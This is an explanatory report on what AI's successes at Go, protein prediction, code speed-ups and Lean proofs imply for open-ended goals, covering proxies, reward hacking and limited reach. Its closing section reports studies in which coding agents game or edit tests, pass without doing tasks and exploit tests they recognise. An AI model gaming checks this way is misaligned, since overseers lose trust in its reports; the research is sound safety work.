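# What AI's successes on exactly scored tasks show about open-world goals

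## The argument and the terms it needs

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems are optimizers. People write down a score, and a computer searches for the behaviour that scores highest. Since the mid-2010s such systems have beaten the world's best players at the board game Go, predicted the shapes of proteins and made computer code run faster. Over the same years several researchers warned that a strong enough optimizer with a slightly wrong score could do enormous harm, but these systems caused no such harm. People who study AI disagree about how reassuring this is, because those tasks had unusually accurate measures of success, unlike a goal such as "run the company well".

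### Objectives, goals and proxies

An objective is the score that people train or tell a system to maximize. A navigation app has a simple objective, in which faster routes score higher. The goal is what the people who set the objective actually want. A driver wants a fast route, but she also wants to arrive without a fine or a scratched car.

A proxy is a measurable score that stands in for a goal it does not fully capture. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a workplace example. Managers want staff to understand some topic, so they require everyone to attend a training session once a year. Attendance is an easily counted proxy for understanding, but staff mostly ignore the session.

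The brief also gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to move a mug across a room in reasonable time without breaking the mug or anything else. The designer might write a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalizes slowness or a wrong final position. That formula doesn't penalize the robot for cracking the handle by gripping too hard. Rudner and Toner call the designer's wish the "ideal specification", the formula the "design specification" and the robot's actual behavior the "revealed specification". This report calls the wish the goal and the formula the objective.

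Many strong optimizers are trained by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The system starts out acting more or less at random and gets a number, the reward, after each step. The training procedure adjusts the system towards whatever brought high rewards. Formally, the procedure looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Animal trainers do something similar with food. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi that got fish for bringing litter to its handler. The dolphin hid litter in a corner of its habitat and tore off small pieces, earning a fish for each. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose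 of the score.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes a "standard model" of AI in which people supply a fixed, known objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Route planners and chess and Go programs fit this description, and Russell adds that control theorists, statisticians and economists work in much the same way. He thinks the model is sound only where people can completely and correctly specify what they care about among the things the machine can affect. Go on a simulated board meets that condition, but recommending a medical treatment does not, because nobody knows at the outset what the particular patient, family and insurer each prefer. Russell sees very little chance of specifying the objective correctly for systems that operate in the real world, and he would rather build machines that stay uncertain about what people want.

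Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, explains why a small omission from an objective can matter so much. When a system optimizes over n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, where k is less than n, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

For example, a building manager might have 100 staff hours to divide between answering calls and maintaining the boiler, with an objective that counts only calls. The score is highest when all 100 hours go to calls. A weak optimizer that gets only as far as 70 hours of calls accidentally leaves 30 for maintenance, which keeps the boiler in decent shape. A strong optimizer moves those 30 hours to calls as well, and the boiler deteriorates. The effect depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours, which is presumably why Russell wrote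 "often" and not "always".

### The optimistic inference and who makes it

Engineers built very strong optimizers for exactly scored tasks, and the objectives of those systems did not backfire. These successes look like a counterexample to the claim that strong optimization always turns an error in the specification into a disaster. We call this argument the optimistic inference.

The argument examined here is a reconstruction. Ben Garfinkel and Katja Grace, the most obvious writers to check for it, both published careful criticisms of the standard case for AI catastrophe, but neither argues from AI's successes with Go, proteins or code.

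The passage closest to this argument is in Garfinkel's 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* The classic disaster stories rely on the idea that human preferences are too nuanced to state precisely, so a machine will get them wrong. Garfinkel answered that machine learning already produces nuanced behaviour that nobody can state precisely, such as recognizing faces or flying a helicopter, and he saw no clear reason why preferences should be so much harder. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also uses faces as an example. She writes that a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but a trained image generator almost never does. If AI learns her values as well as it learns faces, she finds it plausible that it would carry them out better than she does.

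These arguments concern learning from examples and don't depend on an exact rule of the game, so they are harder to dismiss than the reconstructed inference, though the same reply has some force against them. We can count how many labelled photographs a program gets wrong even though nobody can write down what a face is. Rudner and Toner describe that count as a good enough proxy for classifying any image correctly. No one has an equivalent set of labelled examples for "run the company well".

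In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel gives a different argument. If engineers train a house-cleaning robot by rewarding it for reducing dust, it will throw out dusty valuables and rip open cushions to get the dust inside. The engineers will notice this long before the robot becomes powerful, and they will not deploy it. On this view, making a system capable and giving it the right aims are hard to separate, so engineers need better methods for conveying aims before they can build a system that people would want to use.

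This argument rests mostly on how engineers work and little on past successes. Garfinkel also pointed out a weakness that matters for managing a company, which seems much more like planning a city than dusting a house. If a system plans cities, methods might be good enough to make its plans look sensible without making them right, and the consequences might be too subtle for anyone to notice the difference.

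Grace bases one argument on a real-world example: corporations are powerful and pursue goals that do not match everyone else's, yet they have not destroyed humanity. She says that if the case for catastrophe held as written, it would apply to them too. She allows that corporations may differ from the feared machines because they consist of people, who can rein them in, or because they are less intelligent or less coherent. But then, she argues, the case for catastrophe should mention those features explicitly. This is a fair demand, and we cannot meet it by pointing to exact scores.

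The question has become practical for people who build AI systems. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict agents that reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience, whereas today's language models learn mostly from human text. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat Go champions, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful future systems may resemble the game-playing program MuZero more than a language model. He reads Silver and Sutton as treating making such systems follow human commands as a straightforward problem that they already know in outline how to solve, and he strenuously disagrees.

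### The reply

A commenter on Byrnes's post gave the core of the reply, which is that pure reinforcement learning succeeded with programs like AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, in domains where reward hacking was basically no concern. The commenter's reason was that it is easy to make a game that a player cannot hack. The full reply has four steps.

1. The celebrated systems had exact scores that cost little to compute.
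2. They worked in closed domains.
3. The goals that would transform the world, if an AI system achieved them, have neither an exact, cheap score nor a closed domain.
4. So the celebrated systems tell us little about what happens when a strong optimizer pursues such a goal.

The notion of an exact score goes back to the beginnings of the field. McCarthy (1956), in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, called a problem well-defined if there is a test that confirms a correct solution in a finite number of steps. Given a wrong solution, the test may reject it or run forever. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name, has nearly the same definition and adds that the test should be mechanical.

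A mechanical test of this sort is called a checker. It is a program or fixed procedure that scores an attempt without judgment. In sudoku, for example, filling the grid may take an hour, but anyone can check a full grid in a minute by looking for repeated digits.

McCarthy saw that a checker already gives you a way to solve the problem, though a bad one. The test is a function f that a machine computes, and solving the problem means finding an input n for which f(n) equals the required answer r. A machine can try n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, giving each candidate a few steps at a time so that a computation that never ends doesn't keep it from trying the others. If a solution exists, the machine will find it. McCarthy compared the efficiency of this method to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays. In his 1982 *Commentary on "The inversion ..."*, he recalled that the idea had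 not seemed promising even when he wrote the paper in the summer of 1952, and pointed out that such methods use no common-sense knowledge. This bears on the present dispute because it means a search against a checker can succeed without any grasp of what people want, provided the checker already encodes what they want.

McCarthy ends his 1956 paper by conceding that not every worthwhile problem is well-defined. His example is a problem with more or less satisfactory answers and no way to decide, in reasonable time, whether a given answer can be improved. Read strictly, this also excludes some of the celebrated tasks, since nobody can usually tell whether a piece of code is as fast as it could be. But timing two programs shows which is faster, and an optimizer can use that result. So the reply needs a slightly wider notion than McCarthy's, an exact score that ranks attempts even where no test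 can certify the best one.

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a modern list of what makes a score good to train on. Everyone should agree on what a good solution is. Checking should take seconds, many checks should be able to run at once, and the result should closely track the solution's real quality. The check should also rank solutions, to show which attempts are closer to succeeding. McCarthy's blind enumeration lacked that information. Wei contrasts such tasks with devising a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test.

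When no checker exists, a task needs a judge, a person or trained model whose rating serves as the score. In diving competitions, for example, no instrument measures the elegance of a dive, so a panel awards points, and a diver who wants to win learns what panels like.

The other part of the reply concerns closed domains, where the possible actions and the consequences that count are fixed and known in advance. Noughts and crosses has nine squares, and nothing that happens off the grid affects who wins. In the open world, actions have consequences that nobody listed beforehand and that may matter. Dragan's *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* gives the example of a robot sent to clean a room containing a beautifully built house of cards that the instruction did not mention.

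Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, remembers watching AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol and worrying about this contrast. She says that in Go "the goal was very clear", unlike in her work on self-driving cars. Crossing a double line is illegal in California, but a car should sometimes do it, and she did not know how to write down when. In Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo, also describes the real world as messy and unbounded.

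As Dragan says, a language model asked about the house of cards would now know to leave it standing. Her worry now is that developers still have no reliable way to turn a model's knowledge of human wishes into the objective that training maximizes. This also somewhat weakens the comparison with faces, since a system can understand very well what people value while its objective rewards something else.

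Russell gives an example of a goal on the scale that step 3 covers, which is to raise everyone on Earth, sustainably, to a respectable standard of living. He takes "respectable" to mean the 88th percentile in the United States, which implies world output rising from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. He uses the figure only to show what is at stake. As an objective, it would be a familiar kind of proxy, because output could reach $750 trillion unsustainably and without raising everyone to that standard.

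The fourth step needs more support than the first three give it, because two situations can differ in many ways that don't affect the outcome. The reply has to show that exact scores and closed domains help explain the good record. There are two decent reasons to think so. The first is that the record may reflect selection. Rudner and Toner observe that a good-enough proxy was relatively easy to find for many of the tasks on which machine learning advanced most. Wei goes further and claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If they are right, AI's successes so far are largely on tasks with good scores, and the list of successes would look much the same whether or not bad scores are dangerous.

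The other reason seems to me the stronger one, and it is simpler.

In Go, the objective and the goal are the same, because winning the game is exactly what the designers wanted. A case like this, with no error in the objective, cannot show how strong optimization affects such an error.

Some objectives did contain errors, and those objectives backfired. Rudner and Toner mention a boat in a racing video game that earned the most points by looping endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly on fire, without finishing the race, and a noughts-and-crosses program that won by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. An optimist can fairly point out that nobody came to harm. But Rudner and Toner explain that errors in simple, circumscribed applications tend to be found quickly and do limited damage when they aren't. The lack of harm therefore reflects the setting and isn't evidence that bad objectives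 are safe to give to strong optimizers.

### Three ways around the reply

An optimist can accept the first two steps and still resist the conclusion. Perhaps people can split a large task into parts that each have a checker, as a builder divides a house into jobs that an inspector can pass or fail, or train a judge on human ratings and use its verdicts as the score. In one experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, a simulated robot learned a backflip from hundreds of human choices between pairs of videos, without anyone writing a formula for one. Either method, if it worked well enough, would weaken step 3 by giving an open-ended goal a usable score.

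The remaining possibility is carry-over, where skill or aims learned on one kind of task show up on another, as when a child who learned to count with blocks can count money. Carry-over would weaken step 4 but not step 3. "Run the company well" would still lack an exact score, but training on tasks that have one might produce a system fit for the job. However, skill and aims need not carry over together. A model could apply the planning ability it acquired on code to management, but also keep a habit of satisfying whatever test it is given.

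## How the celebrated systems were scored

The reply's opening claim, that the celebrated systems had exact scores that took little computation, is broadly right. Programs could score AlphaGo Zero, AlphaFold 2, AlphaDev and the computer-checked proofs of 2026 without anyone rating the results by eye. The exactness had three sources. In Go, the rules define success. For proofs, and for whether code gives correct answers, a formal test decides, although somebody must still state the right theorem or choose the right test. For protein structures and the speed of code, the score depends on physical measurements and covers only what people have measured.

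### The rules of Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero to learn the game without studying human play. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that it beat the earlier, champion-defeating AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. It needed three days of training, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). DeepMind gave the program only the rules, according to Colyer's (2017) walk-through of the paper.

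The program learned by playing against itself. A neural network, which is a program with many adjustable numbers, took a board position and produced a probability for each possible move and a prediction of who would win. A search procedure used both to look ahead and choose a better move than the network would have chosen alone. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its prediction closer to the actual result, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved network then made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from.

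Everything in this loop depends on the +1 or −1, which a computer determines by counting points on a finished board. The count takes a tiny fraction of a second and needs no expert.

The score ignores a win's margin and style, so a win by half a point earns the same +1 as a win by fifty. These omissions are harmless because DeepMind wanted a program that wins. The same score would be a poor proxy for a Go teacher who wanted a patient sparring partner for beginners, since a program that maximizes it would beat every pupil.

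### Proofs and the statements they prove

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematical proof is code that a computer can check. Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe its design in *Lean*, the notes to a lecture at MIT. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks every proof, so it doesn't matter whether a great mathematician or an unreliable chatbot wrote it. The AI system takes a theorem written in Lean's formal language and produces a proof, which the kernel accepts or rejects.

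This is very useful for problems that attract many wrong proofs. The best-known example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about a function that encodes the prime numbers. People announce proofs of it every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no version for human readers (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis.

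Two weeks later an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, every smooth four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. A single counterexample refutes the conjecture, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the theorem Lean accepted concerns exactly one counterexample. The accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many, but the Lean theorem does not cover that claim.

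The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, but people have to check that the statement is the one they meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of how this can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard's two-line Lean version looks right at first glance but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

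That mistake would do little harm, because the kernel would reject every attempted proof. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is worse. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would be true only because no number met the condition. The kernel would accept a short proof of it, and an optimizer rewarded for accepted proofs would gain nothing by searching further.

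Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. Buzzard's Xena post describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem. The statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. In a recent machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the company Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

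Sometimes the formal statement is narrower than the paper's main result. OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that in around 38 of those cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For one paper on a problem open since 1960, the Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

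The statements of the two famous results are more trustworthy, because they come from Mathlib or closely follow it, and human experts have checked Mathlib carefully. Alpöge released the code as a proof of the broader generalized Riemann hypothesis, while the confirmation that Torres describes covers Mathlib's statement of the original hypothesis. For the Poincaré result, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) counts 327,902 lines of Lean behind a theorem that negates a statement adapted from Mathlib. The audit also searched the text for "sorry", the Lean keyword that lets an author skip a step, and found none in the proof. The kernel could still be flawed, since Lean has had at least one bug that undermined its guarantee, but it is a small program that people only need to get right once for all proofs.

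Checking a short proof takes seconds, but the largest proofs take much more time and memory. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, also from 2026, has over 13.4 million lines. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard reports that compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling all of Mathlib, on a machine with 96 processor cores, after his own computer ran out of memory. This still takes much less effort than having experts referee thousands of pages.

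Buzzard has a grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem himself, and he doesn't think Anthropic's proof has finished his job. He also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document that lets people explore the modern proof. Anthropic formalized an older proof of a theorem that mathematicians were already almost certain was true, so in his view the result tells them essentially nothing new about mathematics. Lean's check is a very good measure of whether a theorem holds, but a proof in 17 million lines of code could pass it and still add little for years to mathematicians' understanding of why the theorem holds.

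AlphaGo Zero trained directly on the outcome of each game it played. Claude, by contrast, is a general language model whose training covered far more than mathematics, and a Lean check of its finished proof doesn't show which scores were used to train it. The 2026 proofs are therefore good examples of exactly scored results, but weaker examples of what systems trained on a single exact score can do.

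### Tests and timing for code

AlphaDev, a DeepMind system, searched for faster ways to sort short lists of numbers. Larger sorting programs call these routines repeatedly, so small savings add up. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes the search as a single-player game. At each move, AlphaDev adds one low-level instruction to the program. Its input is the program so far and the contents of the processor's memory after the program runs on some test inputs. The reward has one part for correctness and another for speed.

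To test correctness, the checker runs the program on test lists and compares each output with the correctly sorted list. Three different numbers have only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so the checker can easily try them all. For another routine, which unpacks numbers from a Google data format, Mankowitz and colleagues used 80 inputs that covered common uses and had known outputs. Both tests are mechanical, but the second is a proxy for correctness, because a program could pass all 80 cases and still fail on an uncommon input. Whoever chooses the test cases has the same responsibility as the person who states a theorem for Lean.

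The simplest speed score was a count of instructions, because shorter programs tend to be faster when the processor runs every instruction in order. In that setting, AlphaDev found a 17-instruction program for sorting three numbers, where the best human program had 18. It matched the human record of 28 for four numbers, and for five it needed 42 instead of 46. The researchers also worked through roughly 10³² possible programs in a little over three days and showed that none shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. McCarthy's strict kind of test, which confirms that a solution is the best, was therefore feasible for three numbers but not for four or more.

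The number of instructions stops being a good guide to speed once programs contain branches, where the processor takes different paths for different inputs. For these programs, Mankowitz and colleagues measured the running time itself. They collected 1,000 measurements for each candidate, running the program on 10,000 random inputs each time. They then took the fifth percentile, meaning that only 5 percent of the measurements were faster. They reasoned that other activity on the computer nearly always makes a program look slower, so the fast end of the range is the most trustworthy.

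AlphaDev's developers measured running times on ten machines during training and on a hundred for the final comparison. They also trained AlphaDev to predict running times. These predictions guided most of the search, so the developers had to measure fewer than 0.002 percent of the programs it generated, and they used those measurements to correct the predictions.

The programs AlphaDev found this way ran about 4 to 6 percent faster than the human benchmarks for lists of up to three, four or five numbers. The unpacking routine ran about three times as fast as its benchmark. When the team rewrote the sorting routines for a standard C++ library, which several million people use, they measured improvements of up to 70 percent on lists of five elements and about 1.7 percent on lists of more than 250,000. Those figures hold for the three processor families and the number types the team tested,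 and a different processor could give a different ranking.

For the five-number sort, AlphaDev found a program with 42 instructions, but the team put a 43-instruction version into the library, which led to more efficient C++ code. Instruction count was an exact score, yet the program that scored best was not the one the engineers wanted. They noticed because they measured efficiency, which was what they cared about, before they released anything.

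The score also doesn't measure how readable a program is or whether anyone can maintain it. This probably matters little for a few dozen instructions deep inside a library, but a great deal for a large application that many people must edit.

### Structures that laboratories had already measured

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind system, predicts that shape. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works from the protein's amino acid sequence, the sequences of related proteins and, where available, the structures of a few similar proteins. It outputs coordinates for every atom except hydrogen, and an estimate of how reliable each part of the prediction is.

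During training, a program compared these coordinates with structures that laboratories had already measured. It lined up one small piece of the predicted chain with the same piece of the real one, measured how far each atom was from its true position, and repeated this for many pieces. If dᵢₖ is the error of atom i when piece k is lined up, the main part of the score is roughly the average of min(dᵢₖ, c), and lower is better. The cap c stops a few enormous errors from dominating the average. Calculating the score takes only arithmetic, so a computer can do it millions of times.

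The test that made AlphaFold 2 famous, a competition called CASP, used a different score. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains that teams predict structures while other groups are still measuring them in the laboratory, and independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements. No team can train on the answers, because nobody has published them yet. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, against 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

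Those figures were calculated by aligning the two backbones, leaving out the 5 percent of positions that fitted worst, and taking the square root of the average squared distance for the rest. Leaving out those positions protects the result from flaws in the laboratory structures, but Jumper and colleagues acknowledge that they will sometimes contain real mistakes by the model. The compromise is sensible for comparing methods, but a chemist designing a drug that binds to one of the discarded parts would want a different score.

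The distance scores also barely reflected a more basic problem, which was physically impossible bonds. AlphaFold 2 lets each amino acid move freely while it refines the structure, and it often left the links of the chain in impossible positions. The engineers added a penalty for this late in training and a final correction based on simulated physics. The correction removed the impossible bonds without improving accuracy on two standard measures, so those measures had barely reflected the problem. This gap in an otherwise excellent score did no harm, as the engineers found it and corrected for it.

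The largest qualification to step 1 of the reply concerns the work that scoring requires. Comparing two sets of coordinates takes almost no work, but determining a single structure in a laboratory takes months to years. By 2021 scientists had done this for around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. After decades of work, their experiments covered just 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021). DeepMind could check its predictions easily because other people had already done these experiments. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, also credits them as part of the foundation of AlphaFold's success.

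A predicted structure can't be checked until somebody measures the protein experimentally. Until then, AlphaFold's own reliability estimate can help biologists decide which predictions to trust. In a test on 10,795 protein chains, the estimate had a correlation of 0.76 with the true accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the estimate comes from the model that made the prediction, so it isn't an independent check.

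DeepMind also used AlphaFold's own predictions to train it. An early version of the model predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and the team kept the confident predictions as extra training examples, treating them as correct answers. The final model drew 75 percent of its training examples from these predictions and 25 percent from laboratory structures. This worked, as the competition confirmed by comparing the final model's predictions with real measurements. But exact scoring against real measurements was a smaller part of AlphaFold's training than its reputation suggests.

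Even a perfect score would leave out some of a protein's biology. Jumper and colleagues describe the system's output as the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. A protein may take other shapes in a living cell, and the score doesn't measure what the protein does there. The system was also much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with different proteins.

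### What makes a task easy to train on

These cases fit a pattern that the AI researcher Karpathy describes in *Verifiability*. In the 1980s, he writes, programmers could automate a task, such as typing or bookkeeping, if they could specify the steps. With machine learning, they can automate a task if they can verify the result. Go fits this pattern because anyone who knows the rules can tell who won, even though nobody can write down how to play like a champion.

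Karpathy gives three conditions for a task on which an AI system can practise. The task must be resettable, so the system can start a fresh attempt; efficient, so it can make a great many attempts; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each one. A Go program meets all three by clearing the board and playing again. Running a company fails the first, because nobody can return to last January and try a different strategy with the same customers and competitors.

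The column headings in the table below are Wei's five properties of a good training score. Wei's "verifier's law" says that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The July 2025 essay goes further and claims that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei adds that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. A teacher with an answer key can mark a mathematics test in minutes, and a programmer with good test cases doesn't need to read every line of code. The Protein Data Bank was an extremely expensive answer key of this kind.

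Wei did not rate these four systems or a company, so the ratings below are judgement calls.

| Task | Agreement on what is good | Fast to check | Many checks at once | Score tracks quality | Ranks attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at Go | Yes, by the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: one game gives a win or a loss, many games give a win rate |
| Predicting protein structures | Mostly | Yes, after a laboratory has measured the structure | Yes, for measured structures | Mostly, within the limits of the experiment | Yes, by distance |
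| Speeding up code | Yes, for correct output and speed | Yes, though timing needs many repeats | Yes, with enough machines | Mostly, for the inputs and processors tested | Yes, by running time |
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Yes, once people agree on the statement | Yes for short proofs, no for the largest | Yes | Yes for validity, no for insight | No: a proof passes or fails |
| Running a company well | No: owners, staff and customers want different things | No: results can take years | No: each company has one history | No: luck and the wider economy interfere | Only through proxies such as profit |

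The large gap between the first four rows and the last supports the reply. The first four rows also differ among themselves. Lean proofs, for example, do badly on the last property, yet AI systems have proved some of the hardest theorems in mathematics. Wei partly answers this by pointing out that most popular AI tests also mark each answer right or wrong, and that averaging over many questions turns those marks into a graded score.

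The evidence for the law is weaker than its name suggests. Wei argues that most AI benchmarks (standard tests of ability) are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also writes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years had the first four properties, and that tests without them would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. "Proportional" also has no precise meaning here, since nobody has a unit for verifiability. The law is better read as a rule of thumb with a plausible mechanism, which is that a system will learn quickly if it can make many attempts and get a clear signal from each one.

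Verifier's law concerns how easily a system learns a task, not whether the result is safe or even desirable. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and the amount of time people spend watching videos. A website can measure viewing time precisely for millions of people, so it is easy to train a system to increase it, whether or not viewers are later glad they watched.

The fourth property on Wei's list, that the score should track the real quality of a solution, comes closest to safety. However, a score can track quality well across ordinary attempts and still rank the wrong solution first. In a minor example, AlphaDev's instruction count ranked the 42-instruction program above the one the engineers preferred.

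## Exact scoring and limited reach as separate protections

The ranking error in AlphaDev's instruction count did no harm, partly because AlphaDev could only assemble short programs for its engineers to test. A system's reach is the range of things its actions can affect, including its own scoring, and AlphaDev had very little.

The reply to the optimistic inference bundles exact scores with closed domains, because Go has both. A task can have one without the other.

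| | Closed domain | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact score** | Winning at Go | Maximizing a bank balance |
| **Inexact score** | Making pictures that people rate highly | Running a company well |

A bank balance is exact to the penny. But a system that could send emails, sign contracts and move money might raise the balance by cheating customers or leaving suppliers unpaid. A picture generator has the opposite combination. Nobody can write a formula for a good picture, so people's ratings serve as the score, and the generator might learn to make garish pictures that raters like at first glance. However, all it can do is make pictures. (Its domain is only roughly closed, since a picture can mislead or upset someone who sees it.)

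A computer can calculate an exact score without judgment, but whether that score captures the whole goal depends partly on the program's reach. DeepMind wanted nothing except wins from a Go program that could only place stones. If the same program could also send emails and rent computers, DeepMind would care whether it threatened opponents or ran up an enormous bill, and a score of +1 or −1 for the game would leave both out. The score would still be exact, but it would be a proxy for what DeepMind wanted and would no longer meet Russell's condition for a fixed objective.

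### What limited reach prevents

On each turn, a Go program can only place a stone on one of at most 361 points or pass, so even a completely wrong objective could not have caused a disaster. If DeepMind had accidentally given the +1 to the loser, training would have produced a program that was very good at losing, and the company would have wasted the electricity used to train it.

A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could be catastrophic, makes a similar point about chess in a comment on the online forum post *Chess bots do not have goals*. When a system has few possible outputs, people can list them all in advance and confirm that none is dangerous, but a general system has far too many outputs for this.

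Some real systems in closed domains have had faulty scores. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover in front of the ball instead, which fooled the person rating it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions a 1998 program for landing aircraft that got a perfect score by exploiting a calculation error in its simulator. A person judged the claw and a computer scored the landings, so these failures belong in different rows of the table. Both were harmless because the claw and the aircraft were simulated.

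The outputs of a closed system can still be used outside its domain. Biologists use AlphaFold's structures, and millions of people run sorting code that AlphaDev found. A bad structure or a faulty program could do some damage, but people choose which outputs to use and can test them first. Part of the protection therefore comes from these people, and it would weaken if they stopped checking.

Limited reach would have been enough to keep a Go program harmless, however it was scored. It is less clear that exact scoring alone would have been enough, and Go provides no evidence either way, because no Go program has been able to act on anything but a board.

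### Coding agents and their tests

Coding agents provide the closest thing to an experiment. These are language models that can read and edit files, run commands and look at the results. Their code is usually scored with a test suite, a set of small programs that each compare the code's output with an expected answer. AlphaDev's developers checked correctness in the same way. But a coding agent can often act on a whole computer, which may contain the tests.

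Zhong and colleagues measured how often such models pass tests without doing the task. They altered the tests in existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while one test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and to stop and report any faulty test. A model that does so fails the altered tests, so nearly every pass is a result of cheating.

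OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 2.9 percent of the small, single-file problems and 76 percent of the larger, multi-file ones. On the small problems it could only submit code, whereas on the larger ones it could edit files and run commands. The problems also differed in size and kind, so the model's greater reach on the larger ones may not explain the whole gap.

A fairer comparison keeps the problems the same. When the researchers gave models tools on the small problems, most cheated more, though OpenAI's o3 did not. The researchers suspect that the models were more inclined to cheat with tools because companies had mostly trained them with tools. On the larger problems, stopping models from changing the tests reduced cheating most among those that had mainly cheated that way, but others found different ways to cheat. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but it took away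 information as well as reach, and the models did worse on the ordinary versions of the problems.

The wording of the instructions mattered at least as much. On another set of small problems, where one test contradicted another, GPT-5 had no tools but still cheated more than 85 percent of the time when the researchers told it only to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. Stricter instructions to stop and report faulty tests cut this to 1 percent. Limited reach therefore limits the damage a model can do by gaming a bad test, but doesn't stop it from gaming the test.

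ImpossibleBench deliberately uses broken tests, so its rates don't show how often models cheat in normal work. Several groups have since looked at tasks that an honest agent can complete:

- Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 security tasks in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Models passed 41.5 percent of the time, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, so they honestly solved only 26.1 percent. The strictest anti-cheating instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33 to 8.5 percent, though four models cheated more under them.
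- Rogero reports an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard set of programming tasks. An AI auditor judged that in 63 percent of the successes the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.
- *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the same tendency in leading coding models on hard problems. Some of them recognized that they were in a test and exploited its weaknesses anyway.
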